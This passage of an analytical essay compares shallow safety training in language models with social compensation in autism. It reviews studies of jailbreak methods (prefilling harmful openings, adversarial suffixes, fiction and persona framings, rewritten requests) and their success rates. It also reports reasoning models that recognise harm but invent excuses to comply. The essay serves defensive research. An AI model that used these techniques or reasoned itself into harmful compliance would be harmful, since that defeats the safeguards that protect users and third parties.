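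Chua and colleagues then trained models so that their signals for recognising harm and for refusing would rise together. Average attack success fell more than fourfold in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the models refused fewer harmless requests. These results are consistent with the original models lacking a reliable link between recognition and refusal. But the training also strengthened each signal separately and taught the models to write refusals, so a stronger link may not explain all of the improvement.

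A model's own reasoning can also lead it to comply with a harmful request. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested models trained to reason about maths or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Afterwards, the rates ranged from 60% to 95%. In many of these cases, the model's written reasoning included an excuse that the user had not given. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences.

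In more than 85% of the cases with such excuses, the reasoning had also correctly described the request as harmful. When asked directly, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. The test needs harmless requests for comparison, because all of these requests were harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The written reasoning is better evidence that the models recognised the harm, though it is not conclusive.

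Recognition may also weaken before the model complies. Yong and Bach analysed one example sentence by sentence and found that the internal signal of harm fell as the excuses accumulated, while a signal linked to compliance rose. When they restored the harm signal partway through the reasoning, refusals returned. This suggests that the signal could still trigger a refusal but had become too weak to do so.

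*HarmThoughts* (2026) distinguishes reasoning in which a model admits a request is harmful but overrides the objection from reasoning in which it redefines the request as harmless. Only the first is clearly a case of recognising harm and complying anyway. Some measures cannot detect such cases. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a sentence of reasoning as safety-aware only if it recognises the harm and uses that recognition to avoid helping, so a model that calls a request harmful and then helps would score the same as one that never recognised the harm.

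### Training methods and refusal circuits

A refusal circuit is the set of model components that together produce a refusal. Researchers look for these components by running the model on a harmful request and replacing one component's activity with its activity on a harmless request. If the model then becomes more likely to comply, that component helps cause the refusal. The components include attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

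In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) examined how the method of safety training affects these circuits. They trained three copies each of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. One copy of each learned to imitate example answers, another learned from examples that included reasoning about whether the request was safe, and the third learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a method called ORPO. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to 2,000 disguised harmful requests, and how often it refused 250 harmless requests that sound harmful.

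| Training | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless refused | Gemma: harmful answers | Gemma: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful answers | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Example answers | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Answers with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
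| Preferred and rejected answers | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Training on example answers alone made the models much more likely to refuse harmless requests, but only moderately reduced harmful answers. The Llama model trained this way refused about 60% of the harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to almost half of the disguised harmful ones. This suggests that the models were reacting to alarming words when they refused, as would be expected from shallow compensation.

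ORPO reduced harmful answers most in all three models. But its training data came entirely from a safety dataset, whereas four-fifths of the examples for the other methods were ordinary harmless instructions. This difference may explain part of its advantage.

The circuits depended on both the training method and the model. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after training on example answers, while feed-forward blocks mattered more after the other two methods. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks dominated after all three methods. In all three models, training with reasoning produced a refusal direction unlike those from the other methods. The ranking of components in some circuits changed considerably when the researchers resampled the requests, particularly in Gemma, so these details are less certain than the behavioural results.

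Nguyen and colleagues also compared the effects of strengthening refusal in two sets of layers. They used the term "recognition layers" for those where activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests, and "execution layers" for those where replacing the activity changed refusals most. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, strengthening the refusal direction in the recognition layers cut attack success by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 in the execution layers. In the Qwen model trained on example answers, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points, but changing the recognition layers also severely damaged the model's general knowledge. The Gemma result is therefore better evidence that refusals depend on a signal formed before the final decision.

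The paper concludes that none of the three methods spreads refusal across many components while also preserving other abilities and allowing small, precise corrections. This is a useful warning against treating safety training as a single thing, but the evidence comes from three models of similar size.

### Do models really recognise harm?

All of this evidence depends on whether the signals that researchers call recognition track harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that the signals may track wording instead. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity, which were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets. But on an unfamiliar set of harmful requests, classifiers for Llama-3.1-8B detected only 7.5% or 29.0%, depending on the training data.

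Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the phrasing. A classifier for Llama correctly labelled only about 21% of the new requests as harmless. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to 96–98%. The classifier had evidently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased.

A classifier learns whatever difference is easiest to find in its training examples, so a poor classifier does not prove that the model understands harm poorly. Asking the model whether a request could cause harm is a better test, since it shows an effect on the model's own judgement. Aziz and colleagues found that a harm score carried over to other languages, which also counts against a signal tied to particular English phrases. But neither result rules out some dependence on wording. A stronger test would be to find the direction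 using harmful and harmless requests with the same phrasing, then check it on new requests.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, studied how 23 models represent the categories of moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into opposed pairs such as care and harm. For each category, they averaged a model's activity over typical examples, then calculated the cosine similarity between opposites. Sanctity and degradation pointed in opposite directions in all 23 models, but the similarity was positive for care and harm in 18 models and for authority and subversion in 21. Safety-trained models usually showed much the same pattern as their base models.

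Two categories can have similar averages and still be separable, so the positive similarity Li and colleagues found between care and harm does not prove their conclusion that most models fail to separate the two. Suppose that care averages (10, 2) and harm averages (10, −2), where the first number is the same because both concern people's welfare. Their cosine similarity is about 0.92, but the second number still separates them. Li and colleagues' own results also suggest that the models separate care from harm, since this pair was the easiest to recover from the models' activity with a simple linear method. Even for this pair, the method explained at most 34% of the variation in people's graded judgements, so the models' categories matched human ones only loosely.

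*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a more favourable result from three base models. The directions for six moral foundations were distinct but related, with an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 among a matched set of non-moral concepts. This does not contradict the 23-model study, because the classifiers separated moral text from neutral text. They could show that a model distinguishes questions of care from questions of loyalty, but not whether it distinguishes care from harm.

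Other evidence suggests that models judge conduct well without having components used only for morality. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found in 14 models that the attention heads behind moral judgements were equally important for judgements about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. Removing ten of these heads reduced the difference between a model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. Many supposedly moral features mostly detected the word "morally". The models still agreed with human annotators 81% to 92% of the time about which kind of standard applied.

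The best support for the probe prediction comes from a training experiment in the 23-model study. Li and colleagues trained four models on about 250,000 human moral judgements using a common method that rewards preferred answers. The models became much better at giving the expected moral judgement, but the organisation of their moral categories barely changed. On one test of Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate rose from 26.2% to 37.6%. When the researchers instead trained the internal categories to match human judgements, the rate fell to 14.7%.

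When a model's answers improve but its understanding stays the same, the result is close to what Livingston and Happé mean by compensation. But this training taught models to answer moral questions, not to refuse requests, so it may not represent ordinary safety training. A control with scrambled moral labels also produced between a fifth and two-thirds of the reduction in attack success, depending on the model, so some of the benefit did not require correct moral categories.

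### Theory of mind without refusals

Compensation in autism concerns difficulty with theory of mind, so one question is whether refusals in models are related to that ability. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from three small models to approximate the absence of safety training. The models then attributed more mind to other things, with ratings on a 0-to-10 scale rising by 2.3 points for chatbots and 1.6 for animals. They were also more likely to describe themselves as conscious.

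Scores on three tests of theory of mind did not change significantly. The largest change was a fall of about 4 percentage points on one test (p = .063), so a small effect is possible. These tests use explicit questions about stories, like the spoken tests that many autistic adults pass, and might miss a subtler change.

Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training changes how readily models attribute minds without impairing their ability to reason about mental states. The training may go too far, since the safety-trained models attributed less mind to animals than people did. The result also matters for the comparison with autism, because it means that models can lose their refusals and still reason about mental states, which autistic people who compensate find difficult.

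### The reverse of compensation

When a model recognises that a request is harmful and still complies, its understanding is better than its behaviour. This is the opposite of compensation, in which behaviour is better than the underlying understanding, as the eye-tracking studies of autistic adults suggest.

These two possibilities look the same on an ordinary refusal test, because a model may refuse a plain request in either case. The table shows how internal measures could distinguish them.

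| | Plain harmful request | Disguised harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for poor recognition | Refuses, with little internal sign of harm | Complies, with little internal sign of harm |
| Recognition without refusal | Refuses, with a clear internal sign of harm | Complies, with a clear internal sign of harm |

Neither row describes every failure. The persona jailbreaks fit the second row, as do many of the failures after fine-tuning. In the reworded jailbreaks, the sign of harm disappeared before the answer began, which fits the right-hand side of the first row. But the same model had shown a clear sign of harm when the request was worded plainly, so this is not quite compensation. The model seems to really recognise harm, but only in some forms of request.

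The probe prediction does poorly if the deficit is an inability to recognise harm. Most of the models examined showed strong internal signs of recognising harm in their ordinary refusals, though the doubts about wording still apply. The weakness the probes found was often in the step from recognising harm to acting on that recognition, and the clinical account gives no reason to look there.

### If the missing capacity is a motive

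The comparison could still hold if the model has a different deficit, the lack of a motive to avoid harm. A model that refuses without this motive behaves better than its underlying state would suggest, as in compensation. When something disrupts its refusals, it complies even though it recognises the harm.

But explaining compliance by a missing motive changes the comparison. Autistic people who compensate have difficulty understanding others, and the woman who had to "act the good will" she felt already had the motive. A condition in which people understand others but care less about them, such as psychopathy, would be a closer match. This explanation also risks making the account impossible to refute, because anyone can attribute any failure to a missing motive. The account needs independent evidence of what a motive would look like in a model.

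A model motivated to avoid harm should have more than one way of doing so. Depending on the situation, it might refuse, warn someone, choose a safer tool or ask what the user intends. It should also find suitable actions that its training never demonstrated, sacrifice more to prevent a greater harm, and behave the same way when nothing suggests it is being tested.

The refusal direction does not look like a motive by this standard. Adding it made one model refuse to discuss yoga and another deny that a harmful request could cause harm, and neither response protects anyone. Moral judgements are not enough to show a motive either. Liga and colleagues found that models often weigh harm to others more heavily than the same harm to oneself, but a model can state that judgement without acting on it.

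Yong and Bach's results come closer to evidence about motives. A model that invents an innocent purpose for the user looks like someone searching for an excuse to do what they already want. The model may have a motive to avoid harm, but a stronger tendency to help outweighs it. A simpler explanation is that training on maths and code rewarded models for always reaching an answer, and the excuses remove an obstacle to doing so. The models began refusing again when the researchers restored the signal of harm, which fits both explanations.

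An experiment could test whether a model refuses from a motive or from habit. Researchers would strengthen the model's recognition of harm in tasks where refusing is impossible or would make things worse, such as choosing between two ways of completing a job, one of which endangers a bystander. If the model then chose the safer way more often across many unfamiliar tasks, recognition would be guiding its actions as a motive would. If it only produced more refusal phrases, habit would be enough to explain the result. The tasks should include equally unusual choices with no harm at stake, and a second model trained only to produce refusal phrases should take the same test, to show how much of the result habit alone could produce.

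## Training safety deeper into the answer

A model that recognises harm and still complies might do better if its safety training reached further into its answers, or if it stopped to check what it was writing. According to the depth prediction, these methods should make refusals hold in more situations but slow every answer. Livingston and Happé likewise expect deep compensation, a slower mental route to real social understanding, to work in more situations.

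### Deep strategies in people's own accounts

*Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism* draws on 136 adults' written answers to online questions about how they cope socially. Fifty-eight had an autism diagnosis, 19 considered themselves autistic without a diagnosis, and 59 were in neither group but reported social difficulties. One diagnosed woman described storing "little patterns in each person and the context", which she consults when someone else behaves similarly. Some participants found such strategies hard at first but "second nature" later.

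*Quantifying compensatory strategies in adults with and without diagnosed autism* scored the answers of 117 of the same people, after excluding the 19 who had identified themselves as autistic. Its checklist has 31 strategies, nine of them deep. One deep strategy is to keep a mental catalogue of what people might be thinking and choose between the possibilities using logic, context, facial expression and tone of voice. Another is to work out what someone wants by assuming they share the values of a character from a book or television series.

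The diagnosed adults mentioned an average of 1.62 of the nine deep strategies and 2.76 of the ten shallow ones, compared with 1.29 and 1.81 for the other adults. Only the difference in shallow strategies was significant. More educated people mentioned more shallow strategies (r = .25) but not more deep ones (r = .02). The missing link between education and deep strategies is a little surprising if deep compensation relies on general ability, but the deep score is a weak measure. The nine deep strategies hardly correlated with one another, and the researchers advise against using the score separately. People may also compensate deeply without being aware of it, and so be unable to report it.

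Neither study timed participants or tested their strategies in new situations, so the evidence that deep strategies are more flexible is self-report. The evidence that they are slow is even weaker. In the first study, 88 of the 136 adults described limits to their strategies, such as being too slow for a fast conversation, but they were describing compensation in general. Deep strategies may also get faster with practice if they become second nature. The study of television conversations comes closest to measuring speed, but its autistic participants were both slower and less accurate on questions that required theory of mind, so it does not show that they understood equally well but took longer.

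### Teaching a model to turn back

Ordinary safety training gives a model almost no practice in recovering from a harmful start. Qi and colleagues added that practice with what they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model is given the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. The resulting text reads oddly because it begins to help and then refuses mid-sentence.

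The researchers trained Llama-2-7B further on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless requests $x'$ and the original model's own answers $y'$. Training minimised

$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term is large when the model gives the refusal a low probability after the harmful opening. It covers only the refusal's tokens, so the model does not learn to write the harmful opening. The second term keeps ordinary answers close to what they were. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. They set $k$ to 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise to a random number from 1 to 100.

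After this training, the model differed much more from its base model at later positions in a harmful answer, so its alignment was deeper by Qi and colleagues' measure. It lost little general usefulness, as its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The table shows how often attacks on it succeeded, including those using an adversarial suffix, which is computer-generated text added to the end of a request.

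| Attack | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% | 92% |
| Changed sampling settings, same requests | 54.9% | 11.3% | 79% |
| Changed sampling settings, second set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% | 99% |
| Adversarial suffix, same requests | 36.5% | 18.4% | 50% |
| Adversarial suffix, third set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% | 71% |

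On the requests common to all three attacks, protection was strongest where the test most resembled the training. A 40-token opening is well within the range the model had practised on. Changed sampling settings can take a model past its usual refusal by chance, and it then needs to recover. A suffix stays in the request and may keep influencing the answer, a situation the training examples did not cover. The 99% reduction on the second set of requests does not fit this pattern, so the choice of requests matters too.

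In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with recovery examples against attacks further from its training. After a harmful opening of 500 tokens, five times the longest in Qi and colleagues' training, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The ordinary Gemma model refused at most 1.3% of the time, so the training partly carried over to much longer openings. The training did not help against an automated attack that rewrites requests, which succeeded 94% of the time against the trained model and 92% against the ordinary one.

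Fifty steps of training on harmless instructions also largely undid the safety training, cutting the model's refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their own model kept its refusals better than the original model after harmless fine-tuning, but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer method. In *From Shallow to Deep*, they started models partway into harmful answers and penalised every further token that kept to the harmful purpose. Prefilling then failed every time against all four models they tested. Requests disguised as code still succeeded about 25% of the time, compared with 75% to 96% for the same models with other safety training.

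Recovery training resembles learning a second script for when the first one fails. An autistic person whose planned question no longer fits might learn to say "I'm so sorry, would you like to talk about it?" That will work in many conversations, but it does not make it easier to tell what the other person wants. Recovery training also adds no time to an answer. Its failure against rewritten requests suggests a shallow rule that now applies at more points in the answer, whereas broad success would have looked like genuine remediation.

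### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Any-Depth Alignment, adds checks during the answer without changing the model's parameters. In a chat model, a few special tokens mark where the model's turn begins. Most refusals in training come straight after these tokens, so the model has learned to evaluate requests there. Any-Depth Alignment inserts the tokens again partway through an answer, which prompts the model to evaluate what it has written so far.

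The method comes in two versions. In the first, the model pauses at intervals and writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted marker. If these tokens contain a refusal, the answer stops there. Otherwise, the program discards them and the answer continues. In the second, a simple classifier reads the model's internal activity at the marker and stops the answer if that activity indicates harm, so the model doesn't write any extra tokens.

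Zhang and colleagues compared several defences on the same Gemma model when its answers began with 500 tokens of harmful text. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests.

| Defence | Extra work during an answer | Harmful answers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0–1.3% |
| Recovery examples | None | 47.0–61.3% |
| Marker, then a short continuation | Up to 20 tokens per check | 79.2–93.6% |
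| Llama Guard 4 | A second model reads the text | 91.0–94.9% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | A written judgement | 95.0–99.2% |
| Marker, then a classifier | About one token per check | 99.7–100% |

This is the best available test of the depth prediction, because the model and the attack stay the same across defences. As predicted, every defence that did extra work during the answer beat the one that did none. But more work did not bring more protection, since the fastest check, the classifier, was also the most effective. It took about 25 milliseconds per check regardless of the answer's length, whereas a separate safety model took nearly 500 milliseconds to process an answer of 10,000 tokens. A 25-millisecond check is hardly comparable to a person working out step by step what a friend meant.

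The classifier also cut the average success rate of four automated jailbreak methods on Gemma from over 50% to 2%, and it still worked after fine-tuning had removed most of the model's own refusals. It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, a figure that excludes the model's own refusals of such requests.

These results fit the earlier evidence that models often recognise harm without acting on it, since the classifier mainly connects an existing signal to a decision to stop. Zhou and colleagues appear to disagree, concluding that the model stops recognising the harm once it begins to comply. They trained a classifier on Llama 2's activity at the end of the request, and its accuracy fell from over 98% to little better than chance once the answer had opened compliantly. Zhang and colleagues also found the signal hard to detect at ordinary tokens in the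 answer, but it was clear at the inserted marker. The information has therefore probably survived in a form that a classifier trained at a different position cannot detect.

The method may let some harmful text through before the first check, and anyone running a downloadable model can switch the checks off. The version that relies on a short continuation works only as well as the model's existing safety training, so it did worse on a DeepSeek model with weaker refusals.

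The most advanced commercial model in these experiments was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025. It refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens. With the marker inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after a harmful opening of 500 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 is now well behind the frontier, and outside researchers cannot simply repeat the test on Anthropic's newest models because they reject prefilled answers.

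In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a small classifier to sort requests. Clearly harmful requests get a fixed refusal. Those that seem harmless go to a copy of the model that they trained with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. The original model and the copy run side by side only for uncertain requests. If their predictions for the next token differ sharply, the program uses the copy's prediction. Otherwise, it blends the two.

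On Llama-3-8B, this reduced the success rate of prefilling from 69–82% to 3–6%. The copy on its own did better, at 0.6%, but it was weaker than the full system against requests placed inside several layers of fiction (6.6% compared with 0%). On Qwen2.5-7B, disguised requests from one set of attacks still succeeded 9.4% of the time, down from 43.2%. Answers took about as long as before, although the second model needs extra memory. Despite its name, SafeThinker does not reason about a request in words. The tests of usefulness covered conversation, maths and database queries, so they provide little evidence of whether the system can recognise a harmless request on a sensitive subject.

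### Refusing more or judging better

To show better judgement, a model has to refuse more harmful requests without refusing many more harmless ones. A rough measure is the gap

$$G = P(\text{safe reply} \mid \text{harmful request}) - P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless request})$$

A model that refuses every request scores 0, because both probabilities are 1. A model that complies with every request also scores 0.

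*ShallowDefend* trains a model to write two lines before each reply, one assessing what the user wants and one committing to comply or refuse. The reward for the last turn of a conversation comes either from a rule that checks whether the decision fits a conversation known to be harmful or harmless, or from a separate model that judges the reply. With the judge, the trained model may also choose to redirect the user safely. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The safety tests use multi-turn conversations, and the two sets of harmless requests test for unnecessary refusals.

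| | Llama: original | Llama: rule | Llama: judge | Qwen: original | Qwen: rule | Qwen: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five tests | 59.9% | 90.4% | 92.9% | 46.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Safe replies, attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 71.1% | 22.3% | 75.2% | 63.1% |
| Harmless requests refused, first set | 10.0% | 20.4% | 21.6% | 7.2% | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| Harmless requests refused, second set | 30.0% | 54.4% | 50.0% | 15.6% | 56.8% | 42.6% |

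With the rule, safe replies rose by 31 percentage points in Llama and 47 in Qwen. But on the second set of harmless requests, the gap $G$ rose by only about 6 points, from 30 to 36 in Llama and from 31 to 37 in Qwen. With the judge, it rose by 13 and 14 points. On the first set, the gap rose by at least 20 points in every version. The models therefore got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but by much less than the safety scores alone suggest. The gap is only a rough measure, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different tests.

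Protection was again strongest against the kinds of attack used in training. The Llama model trained with the rule gave safe replies to 98.8% of these attacks, but to only 58.5% of attacks written by people. The attackers also followed fixed scripts, so they could not adapt when the model refused.

When the decision line was removed from the format, the trained Llama model did worse than the original on attacks written by people, even though it still wrote an assessment. Removing the assessment instead reduced safety much less, and the main effect was that the model refused more harmless requests. Committing to a decision seems to help the model stick to its refusals, while assessing the request helps it choose when to refuse.

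Writing extra text before the answer, without further training, also did little for Llama. Asking the original model to write an assessment and a decision first raised its safe replies from 59.9% to between 60.5% and 66.3%. Qwen gained much more, from 46.1% to over 71%. The difference suggests that extra steps before an answer are not enough on their own to make refusals robust.

Training on reasoning had a similarly uneven effect on judgement and resistance to attack. When Nguyen and colleagues compared training methods, adding reasoning to the example answers made the models refuse fewer harmless requests but barely helped them recognise disguised harmful ones.

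### Can reasoning settle conflicts between norms?

Millière argues that longer reasoning will not fix shallow safety training by itself. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. Many jailbreaks exploit this by making a refusal seem unhelpful, for example by presenting a harmful request as preparation for a class. In his view, preference training gives a model separate tendencies to help and to refuse, and the wording of the request determines which one the model follows.

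People fall for similar tricks, such as a caller who claims to be a colleague and to need a password urgently. Millière argues that people resist better because they can stop and weigh the two obligations, at least when they are not rushed, overloaded or upset. He cites psychological research on moral reasoning but does not compare people and models on the same attacks, so the size of the human advantage is unknown.

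He sets four requirements for real deliberation about norms. A model must notice a conflict even in an unfamiliar situation, judge how much each norm matters there, settle the conflict by weighing the norms, and then act on the result. He finds that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, falls short. In his examples, R1 mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning but still gave a harmful answer. In another case, it refused in its final answer, but its visible reasoning had already disclosed the dangerous information.

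A few examples from one older model show that this failure can happen, but not how often. Yong and Bach provide stronger evidence that general practice in reasoning does not guarantee good judgement about norms, since their models reasoned their way into excusing harmful requests.

Training models to reason about safety itself may work better. Millière describes OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which first trains a model to refer to the relevant safety policies in its reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improves that reasoning, using ratings from a judge model that has access to the policies. In o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, the method reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, as better judgement should. But o1 still failed against 28% of attacks when testers used the most effective jailbreaks from a standard test. In a public competition, attacks succeeded slightly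 more often against o1 than against GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering.

Any-Depth Alignment and SafeThinker stopped most of the jailbreaks in their tests, though neither method weighs norms. For stopping known attacks, these results count against Millière's suggestion that alignment may require a capacity for deliberation. On Qwen, SafeThinker cut the success rate of requests framed as fiction from 84.8% to 0.7%, and fiction is one of the framings that Millière thinks create a conflict between norms.

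His argument is more convincing where the right answer depends on the circumstances. Suppose a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets asks how many would be dangerous, and someone who has just threatened a relative asks the same question. A full answer would be much the same in both cases, so checking its content cannot settle whether to give it. The model has to weigh the parent's urgent need against the risk to the relative. Tests of unnecessary refusals mostly use requests that are harmless in any circumstances, so even a perfect score on them would not show this ability. A better test would use pairs of conversations in which one fact, such as the threat, reverses the right response.

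Reasoning models are the closest match to deep compensation because they spend the most time working out what to do before they answer. If the depth prediction is right, they should be the hardest to mislead. The evidence from o1 and DeepSeek R1 is old, but it points the other way, since both models were still fairly easy to jailbreak despite their long reasoning. Extra computation helps when it makes a model use its recognition of harm to decide what to do next, and a brief check can sometimes do that better than a long chain of reasoning.

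## Whether autism is the right comparison

If a prediction from the clinical account comes true for language models, the reason may not be that the models' behaviour resembles compensation. People learn to compensate differently from how models learn to refuse. Autism researchers also disagree about what compensation is, and other human and animal cases may fit the models' failures better.

### Motives, costs and attackers

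Autistic people often camouflage to avoid stigma. *The workplace masking experiences of autistic, non-autistic neurodivergent and neurotypical adults* describes a study of 223 autistic adults. Those who felt more stigmatised for being autistic also reported more masking. In *Masking, social context and perceived stress in autistic adults*, Scheeren, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2025) had 87 autistic adults report their masking through a phone app over 28 days. The participants masked less when alone and more when non-autistic people were present.

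Stigma may explain compensation less well than other kinds of camouflaging. In *It is More Anxiousness than Role-playing*, a statistical model based on stigma and social anxiety explained 25% of the variation in assimilation but only 9% of the variation in compensation. People also don't always choose their strategies. According to *Teaching higher education staff to understand and support autistic students*, masking is often a response to anxiety, and Arnold and colleagues note that it can become automatic through habit.

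People may compensate socially to be accepted, whereas a language model learns to refuse because an optimiser, the program that adjusts its parameters during training, makes refusals more probable when they improve a score. This difference matters for the novelty prediction. A person usually knows what a strategy is for, so someone who makes eye contact to put a colleague at ease can stop if the colleague looks uncomfortable. An optimiser keeps any change that improves the score, so a refusal may depend on wording that has nothing to do with harm. We should therefore expect models to fail wherever their training examples leave gaps, whether or not they lack some underlying ability.

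People's motives also complicate the clinical evidence. An autistic person has less reason to camouflage among autistic friends, so camouflaging less with them is not a failure. A change in behaviour between settings supports the novelty prediction only if the person was still trying to camouflage.

The cost of compensating matters mainly for the load prediction, which assumes effort that a model does not make.

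Models also face attackers, who can try hundreds of versions of a request, each in a new conversation with no record of the earlier attempts. Past-tense requests, for example, were much more effective against GPT-4o when attackers made repeated attempts. Few people face anything similar, and a determined con artist can find situations in which non-autistic people fail too. Attack success rates are therefore not comparable with how often a social script fails in ordinary conversation. A fairer comparison would use unfamiliar requests that nobody had chosen for their success as attacks.

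None of these differences affects the probe prediction much, because it is only about whether behaviour is better than the underlying ability, however the behaviour came about. The depth and ability predictions also still apply, as long as researchers use the same attacks on every model they compare.

### Is compensation just social learning?

Arnold and colleagues argue that much compensation is ordinary social learning, partly because the CAT-Q's questions about compensation describe rehearsing, imitating and copying others. Clinicians teach similar methods to autistic people, many of whom become more socially competent as a result. On this view, someone who has practised starting conversations for years has simply learned how to do it. The difference in autism may be how long people go on using these methods deliberately, which would be closer to delayed maturation than to compensation.

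Arnold and colleagues also report the charge that the term is ableist, meaning it devalues autistic people. Researchers who see social skill when a non-autistic person smiles or makes a joke may call the same behaviour compensation in an autistic person, as if competence were another symptom. *Autistic camouflaging across the spectrum* (Petrolini, Rodríguez-Armendariz and Vicente, 2023) describes a related objection, that the term treats the non-autistic social world as the standard everyone must meet.

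Defenders of the concept reply that many autistic people value their strategies. Petrolini and colleagues quote Livingston's interpretation of the online study of 136 adults, that earlier research may have overemphasised the negative side of compensation. Many participants had called it fundamental to a fulfilling life. Petrolini and colleagues say that camouflaging can be exhausting but can also help people form relationships and feel less lonely. The concept is also useful clinically, because people who hide their difficulties well may miss out on a diagnosis and support.

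These replies show that compensation can be valuable, but not that it differs from ordinary learning. Livingston and Happé's definition provides a better answer because it requires a persistent difficulty, and ordinary learning doesn't require one. The objection is therefore strongest against studies that rely only on people's reports of their strategies, and weaker against the 2018 study of adolescents, which measured theory of mind separately.

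The same question arises for models, whose refusals might be a skill they have only partly learned. If so, varied safety examples should improve refusals even for forms of request that the examples do not include. If refusals are instead a set of separate rules, each new form should need its own examples. The results on style fall between these two predictions, since ordinary safety examples gave only partial protection against harmful requests for poems.

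Arnold and colleagues found that most camouflaging studies relied mainly on women who were diagnosed as adults. In the wider autistic population, clinicians diagnose three or four males for every female, the average age at diagnosis is five, and about a third also have an intellectual disability. The comparison with language models is therefore with compensation in some autistic people, not with autism as a whole.

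Comparing compensation to safety training also raises an ethical problem. A shallow refusal can hide a model's readiness to give dangerous help, and a careless reader might conclude that an autistic person's social behaviour also hides something dangerous. Nothing in the clinical research supports that conclusion. Much of what autistic people hide, such as repetitive movements that calm them, harms nobody. If hiding it is exhausting, that is a reason for other people to be more accepting. Developers, by contrast, have good reason to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, and if its refusals are shallow, they should train it better.

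### Misunderstanding in both directions

The clinical account places the difficulty in the autistic person. In 2012, the British sociologist Damian Milton proposed instead that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other. He called this the double empathy problem, which he defined as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors" (quoted in *The social self*). The idea is now prominent enough that Milton has given a keynote on the evidence for it at the main international autism research meeting (*Double Empathy On Stage*, Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026).

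An influential early test had 72 people pass a story along chains, as in the game of telephone. Autistic chains did as well as non-autistic ones, while mixed chains lost more of the story. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 311 people at three sites and did not find this difference. For a fictional story, the results were about 8 times as likely if the type of chain made no difference as if it did, and for a factual text, 125 times as likely.

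This result counts against the prediction that mixed chains do worse, but it does not show a general autistic deficit in communication. Autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones (p = .042), which the researchers had not predicted. Retelling a story also requires little theory of mind, so the test provides little evidence about whether people understood each other's thoughts and feelings.

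The evidence on reading faces is also mixed. *Do you feel me?* describes a study in which non-autistic people were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic people than of non-autistic people. This fits Milton's idea, but autistic people were equally poor at recognising autistic expressions.

In *The double empathy problem* (2024), Livingston and two colleagues argue that researchers have defined the idea poorly and confused it with other concepts, and they advise against applying it in practice until the evidence improves. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that this is a double standard, because the view that autistic people have an empathy deficit is no better defined. A review of autism research found 31 conceptions of empathy. They add that many tests treat non-autistic behaviour, such as eye contact, as a sign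 of empathy and so may miss empathy that autistic people express differently.

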